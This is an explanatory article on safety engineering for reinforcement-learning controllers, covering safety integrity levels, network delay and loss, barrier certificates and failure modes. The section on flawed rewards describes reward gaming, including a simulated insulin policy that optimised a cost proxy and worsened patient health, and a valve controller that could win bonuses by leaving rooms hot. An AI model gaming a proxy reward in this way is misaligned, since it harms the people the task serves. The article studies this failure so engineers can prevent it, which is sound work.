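# Safety requirements for reinforcement-learning controllers in healthcare, transport and industrial control

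## What is a reinforcement-learning controller, and what does "safe" mean for it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An RL controller uses what it has learned to run a physical process, reading sensors and controlling a heater, a valve, a drug pump or a pair of wheels. Engineers use RL when the process is too complex or uncertain for anyone to write a good control rule by hand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) mentions smart energy systems and autonomous driving as applications. Such a controller can also injure people, and safety engineers describe that possibility in terms that differ a good deal from everyday talk about safety.

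### The control loop and its formulas

At each step, the controller observes the process and takes an action. During training, it also receives a reward, a number that scores the result. For example, the controller for a heated tank in a chemical plant reads the temperature, fill level and inflow every minute, then sets the heater power. Its reward is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

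The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- S, the set of states the process can be in (for the tank: temperature, level, inflow);
- A, the set of actions (heater off, half power, full power);
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ (full power at 78 degrees probably leads to 81);
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
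- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain all the information relevant to what happens next. In the tank, the liquid's temperature, level and inflow may not be enough, because a hot heater coil keeps warming the liquid after the power drops. The state should therefore include the coil's temperature too.

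The policy is the trained rule the controller uses to choose actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. At 78 degrees, with a target of 80, a policy might assign probability 0.9 to half power and 0.1 to full power. This simplest kind of policy depends only on the current state, but Imrie and colleagues also describe policies that use a series of past observations or the whole history. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, and it is hard to determine why it selects a particular action.

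Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, three good minutes in the tank are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points. Since chance affects every run, training works with the average over runs:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in state s and follow policy π]

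Both the discount and the average matter for safety. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 points for an accident fifty minutes away counts for only about half a point now. Now suppose one policy always earns 100 points, while another earns 102 but loses 1,000 if the tank catches fire, which happens in one run out of a thousand. The second policy averages 101, so plain RL ranks it higher. For this reason, constrained versions of the problem add a separate limit on expected cost.

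### Training in simulation, and what happens after release

An untrained policy will eventually try full power on a full, hot tank. Such trials are dangerous and slow on real equipment, and training needs a very large number of them. Imrie and colleagues therefore call simulator training typical practice for physical systems. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives another reason for simulation, the difficulty of collecting real data on rare but dangerous situations.

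The policy then learns the simulator's physics, including its errors. If the simulated coil cools faster than the real one, the policy will switch off too late in the plant. The National Academies call this mismatch sim-to-real shift, a form of distribution shift (a difference between the situations in training and those in use). Engineers can reduce it by continuing training on the physical system for a while, but this brings back some of the danger the simulator was meant to avoid.

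After release, a policy can either be frozen or keep adjusting itself in use, which is called online learning. A frozen policy no longer changes, so the rule that controls the tank next year is the one the engineers tested. A team can still improve on it by collecting new data, training a new version, testing it and then replacing the old one. The National Academies consider some cycle of this kind necessary wherever a system will encounter objects and situations that nobody foresaw.

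Online learning is harder to reconcile with safety practice, which treats each change to a system as a reason to reassess it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a compendium for engineering students, notes that changing one set-point in a plant's safety system may mean revising the hazard and risk assessment. A policy that updates itself every hour would need that review every hour, unless its designers can bound in advance what an update may change.

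### Safety as tolerable risk

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), an international guide for drafting safety standards, defines the basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the hot liquid under pressure in the tank. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event such as a rupture occurs, and whether people can get out of the way.

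Tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". In the first edition, ISO/IEC defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The change of word doesn't affect the meaning, because "acceptable" and "tolerable" are synonyms in the 2014 text.

Under these definitions, a system can be safe and still carry some risk. ISO/IEC state that all products and systems include hazards and so leave some residual risk, and they describe tolerable risk as a balance between "the ideal of absolute safety" and what is achievable. They advise drafters to avoid the adjective "safe" where possible, because readers take it as a promise of no risk, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example. By the same reasoning, the claim that an RL controller is "safe" is incomplete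 unless it specifies the hazard, the people exposed, the conditions of use and the level of risk.

Guide 51 gives no number for that level. The National Academies say that setting one takes a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and that the result depends on context. For example, the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial and in military use. They cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying. ISO/IEC expect the tolerable level to be reviewed when better technology makes a lower risk affordable, so a controller that met the level ten years ago may not meet it today.

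Designers should also reduce risk in a set order, starting with inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users, which cannot replace the first two. For the tank, the first choice would be a heater too weak to overheat the liquid whatever the policy commands. The next would be a device that cuts the power, and the last a warning in the manual.

### Safety functions and the three roles of a policy

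A safety function brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. IEC (2004), a short guide to IEC 61508 (the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems), gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A second requirement states how reliably the function must do this.

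The safe state here is a stationary blade. An IEC vocabulary entry defines a safe state more generally as one in which no conditions can occur that might lead to intolerable risk. Switching equipment off is often safe in a factory, but not for a ventilator that keeps a patient breathing or for an aircraft's flight controls. Under the process-industry requirements that Lundteigen reproduces, engineers must also identify states that are safe individually but create a new hazard when they occur together.

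What a standard demands of a policy depends on its role.

In an advisory role, the policy proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it, as when the policy suggests an insulin dose to a nurse. Advisory systems still need safety engineering. The IEC counts decision-support tools as safety-related systems where their wrong results affect safety, and it treats any critical action by a human operator as part of the system. The safety claim therefore includes the nurse's chance of catching a bad dose, and someone has to show that she has the time and information to catch it.

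A policy can also run the process beneath a separate protection system. The policy sets the heater power from minute to minute, while an over-temperature trip with its own sensor cuts the power at 95 degrees, whatever power the policy has set. Process plants commonly use this arrangement, and Lundteigen calls the protective layer a safety-instrumented system. When the protection covers a hazard and can act in time, a bad decision by the policy causes harm only if the protection also fails.

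The policy can also perform the safety function itself, deciding when to cut the heater or apply the brakes, with no backup. The IEC treats any control system that carries out a safety function as safety-related, so its standard applies directly to the policy, as well as to everything else the function needs, including sensors, communication links and actuators.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for the required reliability of a safety function, with SIL 4 the strictest. A SIL applies to one function for one hazard, not to a whole controller. Lundteigen gives the limits as follows.

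| Level | Continuous operation or frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour | Rare demands: average probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |

The right-hand column applies to functions that act less than once a year on average, such as the tank's trip. The hourly column applies to functions that act at least once a year on average, and to those that run continuously as part of normal operation.

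SIL 2 in continuous operation means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours (about 114 years). A site with a hundred such functions, each just inside the limit, would still have a dangerous failure about every fourteen months.

For rare demands, Lundteigen gives the example of a SIL 2 function that fails at most once in 200 demands. If the process calls on it once a year, the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. This rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure, so a policy operating beneath a protection system can raise it by triggering the system more often. A policy that drives the tank to its trip point every month raises it to about one event in 17 years with the same trip hardware. At that demand rate, the function is also rated by failures per hour instead of failures per demand, and its designers have to reassess it.

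When the policy performs the safety function in continuous operation, there is no demand rate to lower the hazard rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reprints IEC guidance, equates the hazard rate in this mode with the rate of dangerous failures.

The 2010 edition of IEC's standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sets no failure target for a single system below 10⁻⁵ on demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which it gives as the lowest then achievable for relatively complex systems. Some industries rule out even SIL 4 as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

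### Process safety time

Even a reliable safety function must act within the process safety time, which is the interval between a fault in the equipment or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. This interval depends on the physics of the process, not on the speed of the controller.

Suppose the tank's ordinary temperature sensor sticks at a low reading, so the policy keeps the heater at full power. The liquid warms by 3 degrees a minute from 80 degrees and reaches 110, where the vessel may rupture, in ten minutes. Those ten minutes are the process safety time. The trip is set at 95 degrees, which the liquid reaches after five minutes. The remaining five must cover the lag in the trip's sensor, the time taken to send the signal and operate the switch, and the further warming from heat stored in the coil.

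A controller on the road has far less time to respond. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the controller has 15 metres, or three quarters of a second, to detect it, decide and send the command. Whether a late message is harmless depends on the time available, so a delay that nobody would notice at the tank could cause a collision on the road.

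Safety specifications therefore give each function a response time. Lundteigen's examples include a high-pressure trip that must act within 500 milliseconds and gas detectors that must respond in under five seconds.

### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers sort failures by cause. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time, such as when a relay's contacts wear out. Engineers can estimate the failure rate if enough relays are in service. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a particular cause, and only changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove it, according to The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*. Software bugs are the standard example. The fault is present from the start and causes a failure when the input data activate it, according to the ISO text reproduced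 in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*.

A wrong policy is a systematic failure. If the trained network commands full power for some combination of level and inflow when it should switch off, the fault is present every time that combination occurs. This is also true of a policy that draws its actions at random, because the faulty probabilities are fixed even though the individual draws vary. If a damaged memory chip alters the network's numbers, that is a random hardware failure, and the policy as trained may have been sound.

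The classification first affects how useful redundancy is. Three pressure sensors with a two-out-of-three vote can tolerate the loss of one, but three copies of the same policy reading the same sensors will tend to make the same mistake, so voting among them gives little protection.

A policy's failure rate is also harder to measure. Engineers can count how often a policy goes wrong in a given plant, but that count depends on how often the plant produces the inputs the policy fails on, and a change of feedstock or season can alter it abruptly. The IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard's 2010 edition nevertheless allows a developer to claim the target figure for a safety function after meeting all of its requirements, including those on avoiding and controlling systematic faults. The drafters based the requirements on systematic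 faults on industrial experience with conventional systems. Only the draft third edition, which the IEC put to a vote in 2025, adds definitions for artificial intelligence.

For a learned controller, some of those faults can enter before training begins. The IEC lists incorrect specifications and omitted safety requirements among the sources of dangerous failure, and in RL the reward is part of the specification. The tank's reward has a term for keeping the temperature near the target but none for pressure, so a policy can earn the maximum reward while the pressure climbs.

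## What does robustness to delay and lost messages show about safety?

An RL controller often runs on a computer away from the process it controls, so readings and commands have to cross a network. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei, 2025) gives the examples of process plants, where controllers are in control rooms outside the hazardous area, and of wind turbines and pipelines, which operators run from distant offices. Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, jitter is the variation in latency between messages, and packet loss is the share of messages that never arrive.

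Communication robustness is the ability to keep performing a task when messages are delayed or lost. Researchers usually measure it with the task's own score, such as the reward or the share of successful runs, neither of which measures injuries.

### How a delay changes the learning problem

Suppose the tank's temperature readings reach the policy three minutes late. At minute 10, the latest reading is 74 degrees, taken at minute 7. If the heater has been off since then, the liquid is still at about 74. If the heater has been at full power, which adds 3 degrees a minute, the liquid is at 83. The policy can't distinguish these cases from the reading alone, so the Markov assumption fails.

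For a fixed delay the remedy is to add the recent actions to the state:

x_t = (s_{t−k}, a_{t−k}, …, a_{t−1})

Here k is the delay in steps, s_{t−k} is the latest reading, and the remaining terms are the actions taken since that reading. In the tank, the new state is the reading from minute 7 plus the heater settings for minutes 7, 8 and 9. These determine the probability of each possible current temperature, so ordinary RL methods work again. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) credits Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht with showing that this transformation works for fixed delays.

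The control problem quickly gets harder as the delay grows. With three heater settings, chosen once a minute, and a three-minute delay, each reading could be paired with any of 3³ = 27 action histories. With a ten-minute delay, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. According to Purves and Liò, Walsh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for every combination. Alves Neto (2026) notes in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* that the network's input grows by only one action for each extra step of delay. But longer inputs make learning less efficient, so training needs more data.

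Random delays are harder to handle because the policy's inputs don't show which of its commands have already taken effect. Engineers can give the policy a memory, or train it under many different delays so that it learns to act reasonably under all of them. Both can improve performance, but Alves Neto's comparison of five families of methods lists safety guarantees only for safe RL, which adds explicit constraints, and "None" for the other four.

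### What the CALF experiments measured

CALF (Communication-Aware Learning Framework) trains policies over a simulated unreliable network. Purves and Liò, two researchers at Cambridge, placed a program between the policy and its task. The program drops each message with a set probability and holds the rest for a random time. The policy gets no information about the network beyond the late or missing messages themselves.

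The study compared three kinds of training: ordinary training with no network effects, training with a constant 50 ms delay, and "network-aware" training with a full Wi-Fi model (30 ms mean delay, 10 ms jitter, 2% loss). Each kind produced ten policies from different random seeds, and each policy ran for 50 episodes per test condition, so every mean covers 500 episodes. In the hardware tests, a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) ran the simulated task while a desktop computer ran the policy. The hardest test used a Wi-Fi link degraded to a mean delay of 80 ms, with 40 ms of jitter and 10% loss, which is much worse than the Wi-Fi model used in training.

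One task was CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole by moving left or right. The policy earns one point per step, up to 500, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far. The other task was MiniGrid, a small maze in which the policy must find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

| Training | CartPole, no network | CartPole, normal Wi-Fi | CartPole, degraded Wi-Fi | MiniGrid, no network | MiniGrid, degraded Wi-Fi |
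|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 495 | 173 | 92 | 94% | 44% |
| Constant 50 ms delay | 482 | 348 | 218 | 91% | 64% |
| Network-aware | 476 | 442 | 378 | 89% | 74% |

Network-aware training roughly quadrupled the CartPole score on degraded Wi-Fi, but lowered the score by 19 points when there was no network. This is good evidence that a policy meant for a bad network should be trained under bad network conditions.

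The evidence about which network faults do the most damage is weaker. Purves and Liò conclude that jitter and loss are worse than constant latency, partly because policies trained only on random delays scored 315 on degraded Wi-Fi and those trained only on losses scored 308, while those trained on a constant 50 ms delay scored 275. But policies trained on constant delay scored 218 in the main experiment. The 57-point gap between these two results for the same kind of training is larger than the 40-point gap between constant and random delay.

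The Ethernet results are also odd, because ordinary policies' scores fell from 495 to 288 on a cable with 2 ms of delay and no loss. The paper gives a rate of 50 steps a second for this kind of control, so 2 ms is only a tenth of a step. Something else in the hardware set-up probably contributed, and network-aware training may have helped with that too.

The mean of 378 also implies a minimum number of failures. Let q be the share of episodes that ended early and m their average score. Every other episode scored 500, so

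378 = 500(1 − q) + mq

Since m can't be negative, 500(1 − q) is at most 378, so q is at least 1 − 378/500 = 0.244. At least 24% of the episodes (122 out of 500) ended early. If those episodes lasted 250 steps on average, the share was 49%.

At 50 steps a second, the 500 episodes add up to 63 minutes of balancing, with at least 122 failures. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of continuous operation. CartPole has not been proposed as a safety function, but the comparison shows that a score of 76% of the maximum is a poor guide to whether a failure rate is tolerable.

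MiniGrid's success rate is an even worse measure of safety because it doesn't count collisions. A policy that drives into a wall loses a little time but can still reach the goal, which counts as a success, and the score would be the same if it had hit a person instead.

Purves and Liò acknowledge that both tasks are simulations, without the sensor noise, wear and safety constraints of real robots. They also note that the networks were all local, so the results don't cover mobile networks, long-distance links or deliberate jamming. They expect the gains to carry over to physical robots but say this still needs testing.

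### Barrier certificates: bounding the chance of entering an unsafe region

Some control engineers begin with the hazard instead of the score. They mark certain states as unsafe, such as a tank temperature above 110 degrees, and look for a controller with a provable limit on the probability of reaching them. A control barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number of zero or more and meets three conditions:

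- B(x) ≤ γₐ for every state x in which the system may start;
- B(x) ≥ γ_b for every unsafe state, where γ_b is larger than γₐ;
- E[B(x_{t+1}) | x_t] − B(x_t) ≤ η, so that from any state B rises by at most η per step on average.

If all three hold, the probability of entering the unsafe region within T steps is at most

(γₐ + ηT) / γ_b

B starts no higher than γₐ and gains at most η per step on average, so after T steps its average is at most γₐ + ηT. A quantity that is never negative and averages 10 can't be at 100 or above more than one time in ten. A stronger form of the same argument covers the whole run, not just its end.

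The state x contains old readings and stored commands to account for the network, much as in the delayed decision process above. The average in the third condition is then taken over lost messages as well as random disturbances to the process.

Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied this to a simulated electrical circuit with a constant delay of three steps, where 7% of readings and 10% of commands were lost. With γₐ = 0.0228, γ_b = 0.3131 and η = 0.000076, the probability of entering the unsafe region within 100 steps is at most 0.097, so the circuit stays safe with a probability of at least 90%. When they simulated the same controller with a delay of four steps, the circuit entered the unsafe region. The proof assumes a three-step delay, so a longer delay would need a new controller and certificate.

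*Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to processes with polynomial equations. The controller sends commands for the next few steps in one message, and a buffer at the plant uses them in turn if the next message does not arrive. For a model of a jet engine compressor, with a delay of two steps and 4% of messages lost, the proven probability of staying safe over 100 steps is at least 90%. For the other two main examples, it is 93% over 200 steps. In 100,000 simulated runs, the systems stayed safe at least 99% of the time, so the proven figures are conservative.

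Such a proof supports a much more specific claim than a CartPole score does, because it names the unsafe states, the starting states, the network and the period. It also rests on the strong assumptions that the designers know the equations of the process and that the delay is constant, which excludes jitter. The 2026 paper leaves varying delays to future work.

If 4% of messages are lost and the losses are independent of one another, the probability of losing three particular messages in a row is 0.04³, or one in 15,625. This calculation would no longer apply if losses had a shared cause, such as a lorry parked in front of the antenna, which could block every message for ten minutes.

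The bound also weakens with time. For the compressor, it reaches 1 after about 1,490 steps, at which point it guarantees nothing. At ten steps a second, that would take about two and a half minutes.

The certified controllers are short polynomial formulas designed together with the certificate, not neural networks trained by RL. Control theorists have derived limits on how much delay and message loss linear controllers can tolerate, but Purves and Liò write that no similar guarantees exist for deep RL policies. Alves Neto suggests combining a delay-aware policy with a safety filter, a runtime component that changes or blocks unsafe actions.

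### Time-outs and the safe state

Industry handles unreliable networks more simply, by detecting bad messages and going to a safe state if the trouble continues. *Industrial communication networks* (IEC 61784-3, 2024) sets out the principles for factories and process plants. It treats the network as a "black channel", meaning a communication system without evidence that anyone designed or validated it to IEC 61508, so the safety equipment at each end has to catch the errors.

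The standard lists eight kinds of error, including corruption, loss, wrong order, unacceptable delay and messages that pass for genuine safety messages. OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of an industrial data-exchange specification, matches each kind to a defence:

- a running number in each message exposes losses, repeats and messages in the wrong order;
- a time-out exposes losses and is the only defence listed against delay;
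- sender identifiers expose messages from the wrong source;
- a checksum exposes altered data.

The receiver discards a faulty message and, if errors are still rare, repeats the request. If errors become too frequent, it replaces the process values with fail-safe substitutes. For the tank, the substitute could be a "too hot" reading, which makes the trip cut the heater.

Railways use much the same defences. The European standard EN 50159 covers safety messages sent over networks that were not necessarily built for safety, according to the draft described in VDE Verlag's *Railway Applications* (2025). Railway News' *European Rail Safety* explains that receivers use time stamps and a time-out window to reject messages that are too old.

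The length of the time-out depends on the process safety time. Suppose a sensor sends ten messages a second and the network loses 10% of them independently. Because the tank has minutes to spare, its receiver could wait for ten missing messages in a row, or one second, before timing out. Ten losses in a row would happen by chance about once in 35 years.

A car has far less time, so its receiver might allow only three missing messages. On the same network, that limit would trigger about 32 false emergency stops an hour. A longer time-out would avoid them but use up braking distance. The better solution is to put the braking function in the car, where it doesn't need the network.

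A CALF policy learns to keep acting when readings are late, while a safety receiver rejects readings once they pass a deadline. A plant can use both. The policy keeps the process steady through short gaps, which avoids needless shutdowns, and the safety function takes over when the gap becomes too long.

These protocols check whether a message is delivered correctly, not whether the command in it is appropriate. If the policy wrongly commands full power, that command can still arrive on time, in order and with a correct checksum. The IEC also warns that adding a safety protocol to an ordinary device is not enough to make it a safety device.

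### When stopping is itself dangerous

A ventilator or an aircraft can't simply switch off when its communication link fails. A local system has to take over, and the designers have to show that its actions are safe too.

A policy on a hospital server might adjust a bedside ventilator every few minutes. If the connection fails and the ventilator substitutes zero pressure for the missing setting, the patient would be left without breaths. The ventilator could keep the policy's last settings, but these may be suitable only briefly. For example, the policy may have just reduced support to see how well the patient breathes alone. Switching to a preset chosen by a clinician and sounding an alarm would be safer. The safety claim then depends on how long that patient can tolerate the preset and how soon someone will respond to the alarm.

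Repeating the last command can also be dangerous in flight. An aircraft that does so during a turn of three degrees a second will fly half a circle in a minute. Akbarzadeh and colleagues' 2026 design also repeats the final stored command once its buffer runs out, so it would need a different fallback for aircraft. Purves and Liò describe unmanned aircraft that switch between satellite, radio and cable links and fly autonomously when no connection is reliable. To do this safely, the onboard controller needs its own sensors and a plan for where to go and land.

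In these cases the safe state is continued operation for a limited time. Its specification has to cover what the local controller does, how long this remains safe, and who or what takes over afterwards.

### A stopping-distance example

Consider a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). If v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the car stops after

d = vt + v²/(2a)

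On a dry road, a car travelling at 15 metres per second and decelerating at 6 metres per second squared needs 225/12 = 18.75 metres to stop if there is no delay. A delay of 150 ms adds 15 × 0.15 = 2.25 metres, for a total of 21 metres. Purves and Liò measured similar delays on their degraded Wi-Fi, where one round trip in twenty took longer than 153 ms. Designers should therefore plan for the slow messages rather than the 80 ms average, which would add only 1.2 metres.

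Now suppose rain halves the grip and therefore the deceleration. The car needs 225/6 = 37.5 metres to stop, even with no delay. That is 18.75 metres more than on the dry road, the same distance a delay of 1.25 seconds would add there.

If an obstacle is 25 metres ahead, the car on the dry road stops 4 metres short of it despite the late message. The car on the wet road, with a perfect network, hits it at about 8.7 metres per second (31 km/h). That car could stop in time only if it were travelling at 12.2 metres per second or less. Training a policy with late messages doesn't make it slow down in the rain, and poor grip is only one of the hazards that remain when every message arrives on time.

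### Robust or not, safe or not

A controller can be robust to delay and lost messages, safe, both or neither. Testing it on a network with these faults helps to show whether it is robust, which determines its row in the table below. Its column, safe or unsafe, depends on the hazard, the surroundings and the protection around the policy.

| | Safe against the hazard | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust to delay and loss** | A policy holds the tank's temperature steady despite 10% loss, and a separate hard-wired trip prevents overheating. | A policy drives smoothly with 150 ms delays but takes a wet road at 15 metres per second with obstacles 25 metres ahead. |
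| **Not robust** | A tank controller cuts the heater whenever readings stop for one second. It ruins batches, but the tank doesn't overheat. | A ventilator depends on a remote policy for every breath and has no local preset or alarm. |

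## How can such a controller cause harm when every message arrives on time?

The car that drove too fast in the rain hit the obstacle even though its communication network worked perfectly. Its designers might have chosen a reward that favored speed and ignored risk, used a simulator without wet roads, or left out a sensor for grip. These mistakes need different remedies, and training the policy on an unreliable network rarely fixes any of them.

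### A reward that omits or misprices a harm

Designers can seldom express everything they care about as a number, so they train on a proxy, a simpler reward that usually rises and falls with what they want. Reward gaming occurs when a policy earns more of the proxy while doing worse by the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the risk formally. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are two possible policies, π and π′, for which

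J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the proxy favours π although π′ is really better.

Suppose the true reward for the tank is one point for each minute near the target temperature, minus 50 points for each minute of excessive pressure. The proxy is the tank's earlier reward, which leaves out the pressure. A cautious policy stays near the target 90% of the time and never lets the pressure get too high, so it averages 0.90 points a minute under both rewards. A more aggressive policy stays near the target 97% of the time but has excessive pressure 1% of the time. It averages 0.97 under the proxy, so training on the proxy favours it, even though it averages only 0.97 − 0.50 = 0.47 under the true reward.

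Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxy rewards are rare. If policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same score. Their definition is strict, though, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy.

Training a controller on a proxy reward can make it harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the true reward measured the patient's health and the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. A reasonable starting policy had a true score of −72,600. After training on the proxy, the median true score over five runs was −599,000, about eight times as bad. Training on the true reward instead improved the score to −43,400, so the learning method worked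 when it had the right reward.

Small differences in dose may add up to harm. In the same simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step could leave glucose far outside the healthy range. A reviewer who compared doses one by one might approve this policy, so Imrie and colleagues advise judging an RL controller's safety over sequences of steps.

Similar problems arise in buildings. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a controller for hotel cooling valves. They give it no bonus for using less energy than its target, because a policy could earn that bonus by keeping the valve shut while the rooms got hot. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) adds a penalty for each change of setting, because rapid switching wears out valves and the reward would otherwise ignore that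 harm. The penalty has to be large enough to stop the rapid switching, but not so large that the valve hardly moves.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) try to repair a faulty reward using judgements about which of two runs is better. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on four simulated tasks, including insulin dosing. But the judgements came from the known true reward, not from clinicians, and in the insulin task further training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

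Training with late or lost messages doesn't correct the reward. It may simply produce a policy that earns the wrong reward more reliably.

### A simulator that differs from the plant

A simulator can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong as the plant changes. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives the example of particle accelerators, which change with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling while the simulator stays the same.

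Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, tested how an inaccurate simulator affects control of a real pendulum, which a motor-driven cart has to keep upright. They trained one controller on a detailed model of the equipment and another on a textbook simplification that leaves out friction. By their figures, friction accounts for about 40% of the drag on the moving cart, and the motor accounts for the rest. The controllers had the same network design, reward and learning algorithm, and both learned to balance the pendulum for nearly 20 seconds in simulation. Xu and Tran then recorded five laboratory trials of each. The controller trained on the detailed model coped with disturbances and small mismatches between the model and the equipment, while the other failed.

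Testing in the more detailed simulator gave little warning of this. The controller trained without friction also balanced the pendulum there, and the only warning sign was that the cart went slightly past its 0.2-metre limit.

A simulator built from a plant's own records can reproduce correlations instead of causal effects. The existing controller in a hotel opens the valve because a room is hot, so the records contain many hot rooms with open valves. Ali and colleagues found that their first model reproduced this pattern for some units instead of the valve's cooling effect, and that for most units the valve had no effect in the model. They abandoned the model and now train the controller directly on the records. It is still unknown whether this works better in a real building, because the controller has run only in "shadow" mode on 104 units, in which a computer logs its commands but does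 not execute them.

Engineers often vary the simulator's settings during training, a technique called domain randomisation. *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025) reports that this often works for robots with low-gear-ratio motors, but not where the simulator differs more from the real machine. As the range of settings widens, training less often includes one that matches the real machine.

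Training under network faults can help with part of the gap between simulation and reality. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy that controls the rotation of the hot plasma in a fusion device. The policy followed its targets noticeably better in simulation than in the real experiment, partly because the simulated actuators responded without delay. A slow actuator affects the policy in much the same way as a late command, so training with delays should help. It would not help with the other difference, the smoother measurements in the simulation, or with friction missing from a model.

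### Distribution shift

Even an accurate simulator covers only the situations its designers include. A neural network still produces an output for situations absent from its training, and that output can look as confident as any other. Some designs therefore add a detector that hands control to a fallback when the input is unfamiliar.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured the effect on simulated patients with diabetes. The researchers tested eight "safe RL" algorithms, which limit a measure of harm during training. For each of nine combinations of diabetes type and age group, they trained a policy to recommend insulin and meals for one patient, then tested it on nine others.

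The policies were supposed to keep glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients and missed both for the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or about two to three hours a day. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

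Training on a single patient makes this a harsh test, and a larger training group would probably narrow the gap. The test runs also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, which may explain part of the drop. The results still show that a policy can satisfy a safety limit in training and violate it on a different patient.

Training with network faults, which alter the arrival time of glucose readings, would not have prepared the policies for this shift in how the patient's body responds to insulin.

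### Hidden variables

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in one patient and by 60 in another. Both patients have a reading of 180. Two units bring the first patient down to 120 and the second to 60, which is below the usual limit of 70 for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). A policy whose only input is the reading has no basis for giving them different doses, even if both patients were in its training data. More data of the same kind therefore won't solve the problem.

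Kwon and colleagues' policies also had to act without all the relevant information, because the simulator hid each patient's insulin sensitivity, absorption and clearance. A policy that learns from hospital records, as one for treating sepsis did, has the same problem, because doctors act on things they notice but don't write down.

A patient's response to earlier doses gives some information about their sensitivity. Kwon and colleagues built a glucose predictor that uses this information, but warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate its forecasts. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys learned models that predict the effects of actions. It points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. A network trained only to predict reward may discard that information.

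Training under network faults might help indirectly, because engineers often give policies trained this way a memory, which could also help to estimate a patient's sensitivity. But the policy would have to train on patients with different sensitivities as well as on different networks.

### A faulty reading that arrives promptly

A wrong command and a reading from a temperature sensor stuck at 74 degrees both pass the network's checks. The sensor reading also passes a check for impossible values, because 74 degrees is a normal temperature for the tank.

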